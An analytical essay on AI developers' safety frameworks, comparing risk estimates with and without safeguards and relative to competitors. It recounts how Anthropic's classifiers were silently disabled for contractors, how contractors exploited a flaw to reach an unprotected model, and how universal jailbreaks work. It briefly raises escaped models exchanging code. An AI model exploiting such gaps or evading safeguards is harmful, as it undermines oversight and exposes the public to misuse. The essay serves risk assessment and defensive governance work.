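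Developers' safety frameworks and the European Union's code of practice generally use the result without safeguards to decide whether a model needs protection, and the result with safeguards to decide whether the developer may proceed.

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, explicitly scored each model's risk both before and after safeguards ("pre-mitigation" and "post-mitigation"), from low to critical, in several categories. OpenAI could release a model only if its post-mitigation score was medium or below, and could continue developing it only if that score was high or below. OpenAI also had to strengthen security against theft if the pre-mitigation score was high or above, since a thief can strip out most safeguards.

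The pair of scores also distinguished models that a single score would have grouped together. A weak model without safeguards and a powerful one with excellent safeguards could both score medium after mitigation. If a filter failed, only the second would become dangerous.

OpenAI dropped the paired scores in April 2025. Under the revised framework, it first assesses whether a model reaches a "High" or "Critical" capability threshold, and then whether the model's safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. A model at High needs those safeguards before release, and one at Critical also needs them during development. The first assessment still covers what the model could do without safeguards. The second is now a judgement instead of a score, so readers depend more on OpenAI's explanation.

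Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, rewritten in February 2026 and revised to version 3.4 by August, now includes recommendations for the whole industry. One says that if a model could significantly help people with a basic technical background make known biological or chemical weapons, its developer should make a strong argument that users will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. In February, Anthropic was very unsure whether its strongest models could give that much help, so it argued that it met the standard anyway.

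Google DeepMind defines its "critical capability levels" as the levels at which a model, without mitigations, may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Under its framework, a model that reaches one of the levels for misuse needs a safety case, which a governance body must approve before the model's general release. In September 2025 the company extended these reviews to large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

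The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories define risk levels, at least partly by capability, and then justify why the remaining risk is acceptable. They must leave a safety margin for several kinds of error, including the possibility that someone bypasses or disables a safeguard. They must also state the foreseeable conditions under which their justification would no longer hold, and give independent evaluators access to the model version with the fewest safeguards.

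| Framework | What the result without safeguards decides | What the developer must show with safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | How strong security must be | A post-mitigation score of medium or below for release |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Whether the model needs High or Critical safeguards | Safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Whether the recommended standard applies | A strong argument that users will not become significantly more dangerous |
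| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Whether the model needs a safety case | A safety case that the governance body accepts |
| EU code, July 2025 | Which level of risk the model falls into | Acceptable remaining risk, with a margin for failed safeguards |

None of these frameworks requires the calculation that Clymer and colleagues propose, which uses the gap between two risk estimates to determine how much the safeguards must reduce risk. A developer can therefore satisfy most of them with a strong test of its classifiers and a general statement that risk is low. The EU's requirement to state when the justification would stop holding is the most useful addition, because it makes the developer list the assumptions that need monitoring. Several frameworks also let developers take account of what rival models can already do.

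### What Anthropic claimed in February 2026

Anthropic's February report shows how a developer can justify relying on safeguards. The company thought that a novice would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to make a biological weapon. It was therefore most worried about universal jailbreaks, which work on almost any dangerous question without making the model's answers worse. Such jailbreaks are widely known for models without classifiers, and Anthropic wrote that the threat would be "very significant" without its own safeguards.

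Anthropic then argued that its classifiers had made these jailbreaks rare. It paid up to $45,000 for each new jailbreak, more than 100 people a month were looking for them, and contractors searched the dark web for any on sale. Since May 2025, Anthropic had not found any publicly known universal jailbreak for its classifiers. It had earlier predicted that one would be available on at most 10–20% of days. It admitted that fixing privately reported jailbreaks had taken longer than it hoped.

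On this basis, Anthropic rated the risk from known biological and chemical weapons "very low but not negligible". It gave its estimate without safeguards only in words and provided no figures for attempts or deaths, but its argument had the same structure as the example safety case. The low rating depended on the classifiers running wherever a potential attacker could reach the model.

Anthropic disclosed that some users were exempt from the safeguards. A life sciences company could have up to 10,000 exemptions, a few hundred other people had them, and so did users with US security clearances on isolated government networks. Anthropic described how it vetted these users and listed abuse of an exemption as one way an attacker might get help.

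### Eleven months without classifiers

The classifiers were also off for a much larger group that Anthropic had not listed. Like other developers, Anthropic pays people to talk to its models and judge their answers, through what it calls human feedback platforms. The classifiers did not run on any traffic through those platforms from May 2025, when Anthropic first released models with these classifiers, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's account of Anthropic's second risk report, published on 14 August 2026.

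The cause was a software flag meant only for internal use. It switched off both the blocking and the recording of suspicious exchanges. This common-cause failure left Anthropic without any alerts.

Outside vendors had recruited and vetted the contractors. Anthropic concedes that many of these vendors could not have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers it worries about. It adds in a footnote that before April 2026 such an attacker could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, for instance as a red-teamer. Most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the model. They averaged about 2,700 exchanges each, far more than the dozens Anthropic thought a weapons project would need, though most conversations were short.

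After discovering the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check everything the contractors and others had typed on the platforms. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had written 757 of them, and another 378 came from red-teaming exercises. Staff read the remaining 62 in full, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming conversations. They found a handful of conversations with possible harmful uses but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk.

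The review is reassuring about the 62 conversations but less so about the 378 red-teaming ones, of which staff read only 30. Anthropic itself says that an attacker could have been hired as a red-teamer, and that person's questions about pathogens would have looked like part of the job. A random sample of 30 would have missed every malicious conversation about 4% of the time if one in ten were malicious, and about three quarters of the time if one in a hundred were. Sonnet 5 may also have overlooked some harmful conversations.

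Anthropic disclosed a second failure on the same platforms. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. One of those models was Mythos Preview, among the company's most capable, which was available this way without the biological classifiers for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off access within 90 minutes of learning about it in April 2026, but it learned from an outside tip, after the access had been possible for several weeks.

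Anthropic has now raised its estimate of the risk its models posed in February from very low to low. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité de* (2026) gives the new rating for chemical and biological weapons as "low but not negligible". (Anthropic also raised its rating for misaligned models from very low to low, but for a different reason, its models' behaviour in hacking tests.)

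Raising the past estimate made sense even though no misuse was found, because 50,000 people could have misused the model and the absence of an attack was partly luck. The NRC reasons the same way when one generator has failed and another happens to work. Anthropic also concluded that similar unknown gaps were more likely than it had thought. Mowshowitz considers this the right thing to worry about, since an attacker may bypass the classifiers without a jailbreak and such mistakes tend to last a long time. A jailbreak bounty, however generous, measures only how hard it is to get through a classifier that is running.

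### What an assessment without the classifiers would have shown

In one sense, Anthropic had already done this assessment. It had tested Opus 4 without safeguards and written that the threat would be very significant in that case. Repeating the exercise for the whole company would have produced the same answer and would not have revealed the gap.

It would have been more useful to assume, for each group with access to the models, that the classifiers were off for that group alone, and ask what else would stop an attacker. For the exempt life sciences company, Anthropic could have pointed to its vetting. For the contractors, it would have had to rely on the vendors' screening and the model's refusals, which it knew public jailbreaks could defeat. Anthropic would have seen that the classifiers were the only strong protection on those platforms, which is a good reason to check that they were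 running.

The uplift model gives a sense of how few attackers need to find an unprotected route. In the invented example, each attempt leads to 6 expected deaths with the protected model and 32 with the stripped one. If a share s of the five yearly attempts goes through an unprotected platform, then

added deaths a year = 30 × (1 − s) + 160 × s − 8 = 22 + 130s

The total is above the tolerable 25 when s exceeds about 2.3%. If one attempt in twenty came through contractors, the developer would be over its limit even if the classifiers worked perfectly for everyone else.

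Anthropic could have done this only if it had thought of the platforms, and it has since written that the February report did not consider them as a source of risk. The wording of its standard probably made them easier to overlook. The standard concerns whether people will cause harm by using "product surfaces" or stealing the model's weights, and a contractor hired to rate answers is doing neither. A list of groups is more likely to be complete if it comes from records of who used the model than from a list of products.

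### Noticing that a credited safeguard has stopped working

Anthropic was already monitoring some of its assumptions. In February it described regularly sending identical prompts to its models on its own service, Amazon's cloud and Google's cloud to check that the classifiers blocked the same content on all three. It also periodically inventoried the models it had deployed. These checks were sensible, but they could only find faults where Anthropic had decided to look.

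A simpler check is to compare the number of exchanges a model handled with the number a classifier examined. The difference should equal the number from users with approved exemptions. The contractors' 133 million exchanges, about 400,000 a day, would have shown up as an unexplained difference every day for eleven months, even if nobody remembered that the platforms existed. The check works only if the count of exchanges handled comes from the computers that run the model, because a flag that hides traffic from the classifier might also hide it from the classifier's statistics.

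Red-teamers were asking dangerous questions on those platforms as part of their job, so a working classifier should have recorded hundreds of suspicious exchanges. A developer that knew roughly how many to expect could have taken zero alerts as a sign that the classifier wasn't working. For platforms where nobody normally asks such questions, the developer can send a few test prompts that the classifier ought to block.

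The flag should not have been able to switch off both blocking and recording. If a legitimate user needs unblocked answers, the developer can still log the exchanges and have someone review them. Each exemption could also have a named owner and an expiry date, so it lapses unless someone renews it.

The response plan determines how often the developer needs to check for failures. In Clymer and colleagues' illustration, the developer has two months to notice a failure before its one-month response comes too late. If each check has an even chance of catching the failure, two monthly checks would both miss it 25% of the time, while eight weekly checks would all miss it only about 0.4% of the time. But this calculation assumes that the checks miss the failure independently of one another. If none of them covers the contractor platforms, checking more often will not catch a failure there.

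A safety case also needs a rule for the period when nobody can confirm that a safeguard is running. The nuclear practice is to assume that everything escapes from the building when the ventilation is unavailable, and AI developers could use a similar rule. Until a developer has evidence that its classifiers cover a particular group of users, it should use the risk without classifiers for that group. In the invented example, this means using 32 expected deaths per attempt instead of 6. The developer would have a strong reason to find out quickly whether the classifiers cover that group.

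## Comparing risk with a world that contains other AI models

A developer can test an AI model without its safeguards, and it can also ask how much less harm there would be if it had never released the model. That difference is the model's marginal risk. As with the paper mill, the result depends on the baseline. Competitors' models complicate the choice of baseline because a criminal who cannot use one model may be able to use another.

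*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in London, argues that marginal risk is generally sensible to measure. The total risk from a model is very hard to estimate because catastrophes are rare and depend on circumstances, but a comparison can be informative even if nobody knows the total. Its main objection is to using competitors' models as the baseline.

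### How the baseline changes the answer

Suppose that novices who try to make a dangerous virus with unrestricted help from a new model succeed 4.0% of the time. All figures in this example are invented, and none of the models has safeguards.

| What novices have in the baseline | Chance of success | Added by the new model |
|---|---|---|
| The internet but no AI | 1.0% | 3.0 points |
| The best models of 2023 | 1.2% | 2.8 points |
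| The developer's previous model | 2.5% | 1.5 points |
| A competitor's current model | 3.9% | 0.1 points |

The first row measures how far AI has raised the risk. The second row gives a similar figure here only because the models of 2023 were weak, and a later year would give a smaller one. The third row measures how much the developer's product has changed. AISI used this comparison in 2024 to assess an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it does not measure the effect of the release if novices could already get more help from the competitor. Only the last row measures that effect, and it corresponds to the future without the project in an environmental assessment.

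If a developer measures its model's risk against a world that contains a competitor's model, the competitor can do the same, and the risk then seems to vanish. Suppose the two models are equally capable, either one raises novices' chance of success from 1.0% to 4.0%, and having both is no better than having one. Each model adds nothing when the other is already available, yet together they raise the chance by 3 percentage points. If each is instead compared with a world without AI, each adds 3 points, and the sum of 6 points is twice the actual increase.

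Williams and colleagues point out that courts have dealt with a similar problem. Suppose someone worked in five asbestos mines, and exposure in any two would have caused their disease. Each mine's owner can truthfully argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but courts in some jurisdictions would still hold every owner liable. An AI developer might be in a worse position than the owners if it had recognised a risk, protected against it and then withdrawn the protection because of a competitor, since it could hardly claim that the harm was unforeseeable.

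### The argument for using competitors as the baseline

A developer that wants to relax its safeguards can argue as follows:

1. A competitor has released a model that is at least as capable of helping with the harm.
2. The competitor's safeguards are weaker.
3. People who want to cause the harm can switch to that model.
4. Stricter safeguards on the developer's own model therefore prevent little harm.

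This comparison has some intuitive force because safeguards cost money and turn away legitimate users, so it seems wasteful to keep one that makes nobody safer. Biology offers a partial precedent. People may think it adds little risk for one more laboratory to study a virus that several others already hold, but those laboratories work under strict regulation.

**Equal capability.** Developers find it hard to assess even their own models, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. A developer may have to judge a competitor's model from published results, which often come from different tests and may exaggerate the model's performance. A developer that overestimates the competitor's model will relax its own safeguards without good reason.

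A developer can reply that companies have sometimes evaluated each other's models, and that anyone can test a model with downloadable weights, as OpenAI did before it released gpt-oss. That is a good answer for open-weight models. But the premise is false for whichever developer is ahead, since no competitor's model is as capable. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic may now be in that position with an unreleased model it calls "Model 2".

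**Weaker safeguards.** Companies keep some of their safeguards confidential, and a few test questions will not reveal all of them. Two companies may also achieve the same protection by different methods. A fair comparison would require rigorous ways to measure safeguards, and Williams and colleagues doubt that developers have these even for their own.

Open-weight models are again the easier case, because their safeguards stay weak. A competitor that hosts its own model could strengthen its filters at any time. The developer that had relaxed its safeguards would then have the less protected model, and attackers might switch to it. That developer would therefore have to monitor the competitor, much as a developer that relies on DNA screening has to monitor the suppliers.

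**Switching.** Suppose the new model's safeguards keep a novice's chance of success down to 1.5%, while the competitor's unprotected model still offers 3.9%. A share s of novices will use the competitor's model whatever the developer does, and the rest will use the developer's. If the developer drops its safeguards, the average chance of success rises by

(1 − s) × (4.0 − 1.5) percentage points

If everyone uses the competitor's model, the safeguards make no difference. If 90% do, removing the safeguards adds 0.25 points, and if half do, it adds 1.25. The comparison in the table gave only 0.1 because it assumed that every novice had already found the competitor's model.

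Williams and colleagues question that assumption. Attackers may not know which model is the most dangerous and may choose a famous one instead. They may also find an open-weight model harder to set up than a chat service. A developer could answer that a determined attacker will search for the most dangerous model. That is probably true of experts, but these safeguards are meant largely for novices.

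Even if every attacker knows about the competitor's model, two models may be more useful together than either is alone. Williams and colleagues think a second model would probably add something. If an attacker with both unprotected models would succeed 5.0% of the time, removing the safeguards adds 1.1 percentage points to the 3.9% success rate that the competitor's model already allows.

### Harms that do not depend on switching

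The argument works, at best, for deliberate misuse. A chatbot can also harm people who aren't trying to misuse it, for instance by reinforcing a user's delusions or giving bad medical advice. These people are not looking for the model with the weakest safeguards, so the existence of a worse model doesn't protect them. If relaxed safeguards harm one user in a million and the developer has 100 million users, about 100 people are harmed, whatever its competitors do.

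The risk that people lose control of an AI system can also grow with each additional model. If each of two models independently has a 1% chance of causing such an event, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99² = 1.99%, almost double. Williams and colleagues add that several escaped models might make each other more dangerous, for example by exchanging code, which would raise the total risk further.

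### Competitor clauses in developers' frameworks

Williams and colleagues counted thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks in October 2025. At least six of them (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred to competitors' models, explicitly or by implication. Microsoft and Amazon say relatively little about them. Microsoft considers how much a model adds to what is already available, including open-weight models, and Amazon compares its models with public research and existing tools.

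**OpenAI** introduced its clause in April 2025. OpenAI may adjust its safeguards only after rigorously confirming that another developer has a model with High or Critical capability and no comparable safeguards, and only if the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, stay more protective than the other developer, and share information that supports this claim. These conditions are stricter than Fortune (2025) suggested when it reported that the company would even consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

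The promise to stay more protective partly addresses the fear of a race to the bottom, because a company that keeps it cannot become the least careful developer. But the company could still weaken its safeguards considerably. If they stop 95% of harmful requests and its competitor's stop 50%, it could drop to 51% and keep the promise. Whether OpenAI's clause allowed that drop would then depend on the other condition, that overall risk must not meaningfully increase, and the clause does not define "meaningfully".

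Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. From October 2024, it could do so if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic argued that it would then add little to the risk. In return, it promised to acknowledge the overall risk from AI and to press the US government to reduce that risk.

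In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to halt development if its models outpaced its safety procedures. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". This argument goes further than the one about switching, because it assumes that a careful leading company makes its competitors more careful, or at least does more good than the harm its own models add. Neither is easy to show. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has a separate appendix of commitments related to competitors.

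Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that whether it adopted its own protocols might depend on others adopting similar ones. It removed that sentence in September but kept a provision under which it might lower its recommended security for a model if equally capable public models had weaker security.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, uses two baselines. To decide whether a model has reached a dangerous level for misuse, Google compares the expected harm with the harm expected in a world without generative AI. To decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it may consider what other public models can do and how well their developers protect them. Google reasons that its own release probably adds little risk if those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards. Weak safeguards on other models can therefore make a release easier to justify without changing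 whether Google's model counts as having reached a dangerous level.

Google does not list other models' capabilities as a consideration for safeguards against misalignment, or against models that could speed up AI research. That fits the point that risks from loss of control add up. Google still compares its security against theft with other developers' security for these models.

Meta originally included the comparison with competitors' models in its risk threshold. Under its February 2025 framework, a model was "critical" only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, meaning the catastrophe would not happen without that particular model. If two companies had equally dangerous models, neither model would count as critical, because either could replace the other.

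Meta replaced the main test in April 2026. Under its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, a model can reach the high or critical threshold if it could "substantially contribute" to a catastrophe, which Meta defines as being a material factor. Several models can meet that standard at once. But Meta also relaxed the consequences of a critical rating, which used to stop development and now allows it to continue with sufficient safeguards.

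Meta has also kept more than one baseline. Its framework includes a catastrophe only if nobody could cause it in the same way with existing tools but no general-purpose AI. In its definition of an uplift study, however, the control group has existing AI models as well as textbooks and the internet. Such a study of the new model in the table would measure 0.1 points and could easily miss the 3.0. Whether Meta's staff consider the model a material factor may then depend on which figure they look at.

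Regulators have not settled whether developers may make this comparison. Williams and colleagues found that the EU's code of practice appears to allow a comparison with open models for security against theft, but that it is unclear whether a signatory could cite its competitors to justify weaker safeguards against misuse.

A developer with a firm limit on total risk would need these comparisons less. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn partly from aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. They also warned that measuring risk relative to competitors could let developers weaken their standards collectively.

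### Marginal and absolute risk in Anthropic's Risk Reports

Since February 2026, Anthropic has committed to assessing each threat in two ways. In its reports, marginal risk is the risk its systems add to the risk from other developers' systems. Absolute risk is the risk that would exist across the industry if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's.

Presenting both comparisons makes the competitor argument harder to abuse. In the example of two equally capable models without safeguards, each developer could truthfully report a marginal risk of zero. But if each also had to report the risk in a world where everyone behaved as it did, both would report an increase of 3 points over a world without AI.

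Anthropic's "absolute" risk is itself counterfactual, because it assumes that all other developers have Anthropic's models and safeguards, which they do not. A company with excellent classifiers could report low marginal and absolute risk while a careless competitor put the public in serious danger. The marginal figure leaves out the competitor's contribution, and the absolute figure assumes the competitor has the same models and safeguards as the company. Measuring the actual risk would require a third estimate that covers the industry as it is, and no single developer has the information to make one.

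GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the reports as a way for Anthropic to signal when it thinks the risk from the whole industry is too high. The summary of the February report is less helpful for this purpose because it gives each of the four threats one rating, without separating marginal from absolute risk. The ratings range from "very low" for automated research to "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" for novel chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic kept both kinds of assessment in its August report, and Mowshowitz welcomed them.

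### Doubling the risk in 35 releases

Even if developers compare models accurately, small increases can accumulate. Suppose the rule is that a new model may add at most 2% to the existing risk, and the baseline includes every model already released. If each release uses its full allowance,

risk after n releases = original risk × 1.02ⁿ

| Releases | Risk compared with the start |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.02 times |
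| 10 | 1.22 times |
| 35 | 2.0 times |
| 70 | 4.0 times |
| 120 | 10.8 times |

Six developers that each released four models a year would reach 35 releases in about a year and a half, and 120 in five years, without any release breaking the rule. Williams and colleagues call this the "boiling frog" problem and think it plausible, especially if no regulator or other body monitors the total. A developer that compares each model only with its own previous one faces the same problem, though it develops more slowly.

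In practice, nobody could enforce a limit of 2%. In Anthropic's weapons-planning trial, the margin of error for Opus 4 was about a fifth of the score. If risk rose in proportion to the score, and a developer could call any increase negligible when its tests failed to detect it, each release might raise the risk by as much as 20%. At that rate, the risk would double after four releases (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07).

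The calculation is too pessimistic in some respects. Many releases replace older models, although withdrawing an old model reduces risk only if the developer hosts it. Some releases may add no risk. Defences such as vaccines and DNA screening could also improve in the meantime and lower the total risk.

### A fixed baseline

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes an alternative that stops the slow increase. Its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) distinguishes marginal assessment from assessment against a standard fixed at a particular point in time. If developers measured every model against the risk in 2023, and together could raise it by no more than 20%, they could make nine releases that each raised the risk by 2%. A tenth would bring the total increase to 22%, so its developer would have to find stronger safeguards or wait.

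The tenth developer might reasonably complain that the first nine had used up the allowed risk. Its position would be even harder if one reckless competitor had already doubled the risk. Even a company that released nothing could not then meet the limit, and stopping might prevent very little harm. Anthropic's reasons for no longer promising to halt development are strongest in this situation.

A fixed baseline also becomes harder to measure. An experiment can compare people who have a new model with people who have only the internet, but search engines now give AI-written answers, and volunteers have picked up habits and knowledge from chatbots. Testers could give the control group an old model instead, if they still had one, but they could not restore the other conditions of 2023, such as what criminals knew then about using AI.

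If a developer moved the baseline year from 2023 to 2026, the risk added in those three years would be counted as part of the background. A fixed baseline therefore needs a rule about who may change the year and what reasons they must give.

### The railway rule

European transport regulators have a principle, well known on the railways, called *globalement au moins aussi bon* (GAMAB), or "globally at least as good". Williams and colleagues explain it as requiring that a new system be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. The baseline moves, as it does under the competitor argument, but no extra risk is allowed. After thirty-five new systems in a row, the risk would be no higher than at the start. If each were 2% safer than the one before, the risk would roughly halve, and the next system would have to match that lower level.

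Another difference is that the railway rule uses existing systems to set a minimum level of safety for a new one, whereas a competitor clause uses them as a reason to do less. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading its regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a rival had killed more passengers.

The rule would be demanding if applied to an AI developer's successive models. Suppose the previous model in the table had safeguards that kept a novice's chance of success at 1.5%, half a point above the chance with the internet alone. Without safeguards, that model would have added 1.5 points, so the safeguards removed two thirds of the added risk. The new model would add 3.0 points without safeguards, so its safeguards would have to remove five sixths of the added risk to keep the chance at 1.5%. If they removed only two thirds, as the old ones did, the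 added risk would double from 0.5 points to 1.0.

Regulators can compare the accident records of old and new trains, but nobody has a useful record of the catastrophes that AI developers most want to prevent. A new AI model also often joins existing models, whereas a new train usually replaces an old one. A developer could therefore satisfy the rule for each product while the total risk grew with the number of products. The comparison would have to cover everything the developer offers before and after the release.

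The word "globally" suggests that a railway can accept slightly more danger at one junction in exchange for less elsewhere. If an AI developer could do the same, it might offset a higher risk of biological attack with a lower risk of bad medical advice. The people who benefit would often not be the ones who face the added danger, so the developer would do better to apply the rule to each kind of severe harm separately.

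## When a counterfactual assumption makes a safety case more or less credible

An author who assesses risk as if a safeguard were absent usually gives one of four reasons: the assumption is cautious, it is easy to check, it keeps people from using one safeguard to excuse the lack of another, or it prepares them for the safeguard's failure. Each can be a good reason, but only for some decisions.

### Four reasons and where they fail

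Of the reasons for making a counterfactual assumption, caution is the easiest to misuse. Suppose a company doesn't know how many harmful requests would succeed each year without its filter. It assumes 10, although the true number is 2, and measures 0.1 with the filter on. Assuming 10 is cautious when deciding whether to fit a filter. But the company may also conclude that the filter cuts the risk by a factor of 100 (10 ÷ 0.1), when the real factor is 20 (2 ÷ 0.1). It then adds the filter to a new product, which careful tests show would allow 5 successes a year without it. The company predicts 5 ÷ 100 = 0.05 successes a year with the filter, so the product passes a limit of 0.1, but the actual number is 5 ÷ 20 = 0.25.

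The same exaggeration was cautious for one decision and reckless for the next. An author who claims to be cautious should therefore name the decision and check that a higher estimate makes the riskier choice harder to justify. An estimate that is pessimistic about only one of two options can fail this check. For example, an assessor who assumes that guards will abandon a waste site, but not the hospital that stores the waste now, may favour keeping the waste at the hospital even if that is riskier.

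An assumption that a filter is off is easy to check because nobody has to estimate how often the filter fails. Working out the consequences may still be complicated. Removing a barrier from the Yucca Mountain model was simple, but the result depended on how much water the analyst let in. A good test is to give the written assumption to a second assessor and see whether the two assessors get similar results. The phrase "no active protection" would fail this test on its own, because engineers who followed two sets of official rules for it could report releases of 200 and 110 pounds of chlorine a minute for the same container.

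The strongest of the four reasons is probably that the assumption stops a company from using one safeguard to excuse the lack of another. Suppose a company's service faces 10 attempts a year, the company tolerates an expected 0.1 successes a year, and two teams each build a filter. If each team may count on the other's filter, both can build filters that miss 10% of attempts. That meets the limit only if the misses are independent (10 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1). If both filters miss the same attempts, the expected number of successes is 1 a year. If each team must assume that the other filter is absent, each filter may miss only 1%. The expected number of successes is then 0.001 a year, far below the limit, if the misses are independent, and 0.1 if they overlap completely, so the company stays within its limit even if the filters share a weakness that nobody has found.

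The method requires two expensive filters. It also fails when safeguards work only together, as the cage and tamper stop on the factory press do.

Assuming that a safeguard is gone helps people prepare for losing it only if somebody turns the assumption into a plan with a warning sign, a person in charge and a deadline. The assumption may also describe the wrong kind of loss. Assessors usually imagine that a safeguard disappears completely and that everyone knows, but Anthropic's classifiers were off for its contractors for eleven months before anyone noticed. If a software update raises a filter's miss rate from 5% to 30%, the filter is still running, so a plan that starts with a "filter off" alarm is useless. Assessors should also assume a period during which nobody notices the loss.

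### Worst-case analysis in American impact statements

US agencies often have to decide on a project before anyone knows how much damage it could do. Fogleman's *Worst Case Analyses* describes the rule that the Council on Environmental Quality made for such cases in 1978. An agency that found a gap in the science had to disclose it. If the missing information was essential to choosing between alternatives and the cost of getting it was not exorbitant, the agency had to obtain it. If the cost was exorbitant or nobody knew how to get the information, the agency had to weigh the need for the project against the possible harm. If it then decided to go ahead, it had to analyse the worst case and indicate how likely that was.

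The rule worked well in *Sierra Club v. Sigler* (1983). The Army Corps of Engineers was considering an oil port in Galveston Bay, Texas, where a tanker might lose its entire cargo. The Corps could predict a spill's effects for only the first 24 hours. A federal appeals court ordered a worst-case analysis anyway, and said the Corps could build on its 24-hour model and existing data on the bay's tides and currents. Without that analysis, the Corps' ignorance about the following days would have made the port look safer.

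In two later cases, in 1983 and 1984, a different appeals court applied the rule to herbicides that agencies sprayed on forests and that might cause cancer. These cases were harder because a tanker holds a known amount of oil, which limits the worst case, while nothing similar limits what an assessor can suppose about a chemical whose effects are unknown.

The Council withdrew the rule in 1986 after concluding that worst-case analysis led to endless speculation and distorted decisions by overemphasising highly speculative harms. Under the replacement, an agency had to disclose that information was missing, explain why it mattered, summarise the credible scientific evidence and evaluate the effects by generally accepted methods. Agencies still had to consider unlikely catastrophes, but only if the analysis was based on credible evidence rather than pure conjecture. Business generally supported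 the change and environmental organisations opposed it.

Fogleman objected that an agency that found none of the evidence credible could comply just by admitting that information was missing and stating its relevance. This seems to be the most serious loss, because the 1978 rule had required agencies to analyse a danger when they lacked information about it. Under the later rule, agencies had to do the least about the dangers they least understood, since those have the least credible evidence.

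Fogleman thought worst-case analyses might still be required after the rule was replaced, because courts in at least two federal circuits had already required them. The Supreme Court decided otherwise in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989). The Forest Service planned to allow a ski resort in Washington State, near the winter range of the state's largest migratory deer herd. It expected the herd to shrink by about 15%, but the state's game department warned that the loss could exceed 50%. An appeals court had required a worst-case analysis. The justices unanimously held that NEPA did not require one, that the 1978 rule had gone beyond earlier court decisions, and that the Council on Environmental Quality had given good reasons for replacing it.

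The appeals court had also objected that the Forest Service was relying on protective measures nobody had yet developed. The Supreme Court required only a reasonably complete discussion of such measures, not a finished plan, partly because state and county officials controlled what happened outside the forest. An agency could therefore leave out the pessimistic assumption and proceed before the safeguards were settled. The 1986 rule and the rest of the Council's regulations are no longer in force.

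After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010 and the Fukushima nuclear meltdowns in 2011, several legal scholars called for the 1978 rule to return. One argued that agencies were more likely to impose extra safety measures if they had analysed the worst case. Aagaard (2012), in *A Functional Approach to Risks and Uncertainties Under NEPA*, disagreed. He thought it was often unclear which scenario is the worst, since some must be too unlikely to examine. He also argued that uncertainty is so common in environmental planning that no agency could analyse a worst case for every significant uncertainty. And because agencies tend to play down remote dangers while opponents tend to dwell on them, he expected the two sides to fight over the scenario instead of planning for a range of outcomes. He wanted agencies to consider probability, severity and uncertainty together, and to explain how they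 affected the decision.

His point about choosing the scenario is a good argument against assuming "the worst case", but a weaker one against assuming "the request filter is off", because an assessor who removes a named safeguard doesn't have to decide how bad a scenario should be. People can still argue about what else to hold fixed, such as the number of attackers. The political objection applies to both methods, since a company's critics will quote the risk without the filter while the company quotes the risk with it.

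### How readers react to alarming figures

Two experiments suggest that the critics' figure may have more effect. In *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (2001), Rottenstreich and Hsee asked people how much they would pay to avoid a painful electric shock. The median answer was $7 when the chance of a shock was 1% and $10 when it was 99%. For a possible loss of $20, the answers were $1 and $18, so probability made much less difference when people imagined a shock. In *Alarmist Decisions with Divergent Information* (1997), Viscusi gave people conflicting estimates of a risk and found that they put too much weight on the higher one.

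Someone who reads that 10 attacks a year would succeed without filters and 0.05 with them may therefore remember mainly the 10. But neither experiment involved a risk estimated with a safeguard removed, so it is uncertain whether a clear label would prevent the mistake. Researchers could easily find out by giving some readers both figures and others only one, then asking all of them how many attacks they expect.

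### The Nimrod safety case

Assuming that a system is protected when it isn't can be far more dangerous than assuming that a safeguard is absent. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had reached a very hot air pipe in a bay that had no automatic fire suppression and that the crew couldn't get to. Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, led the inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

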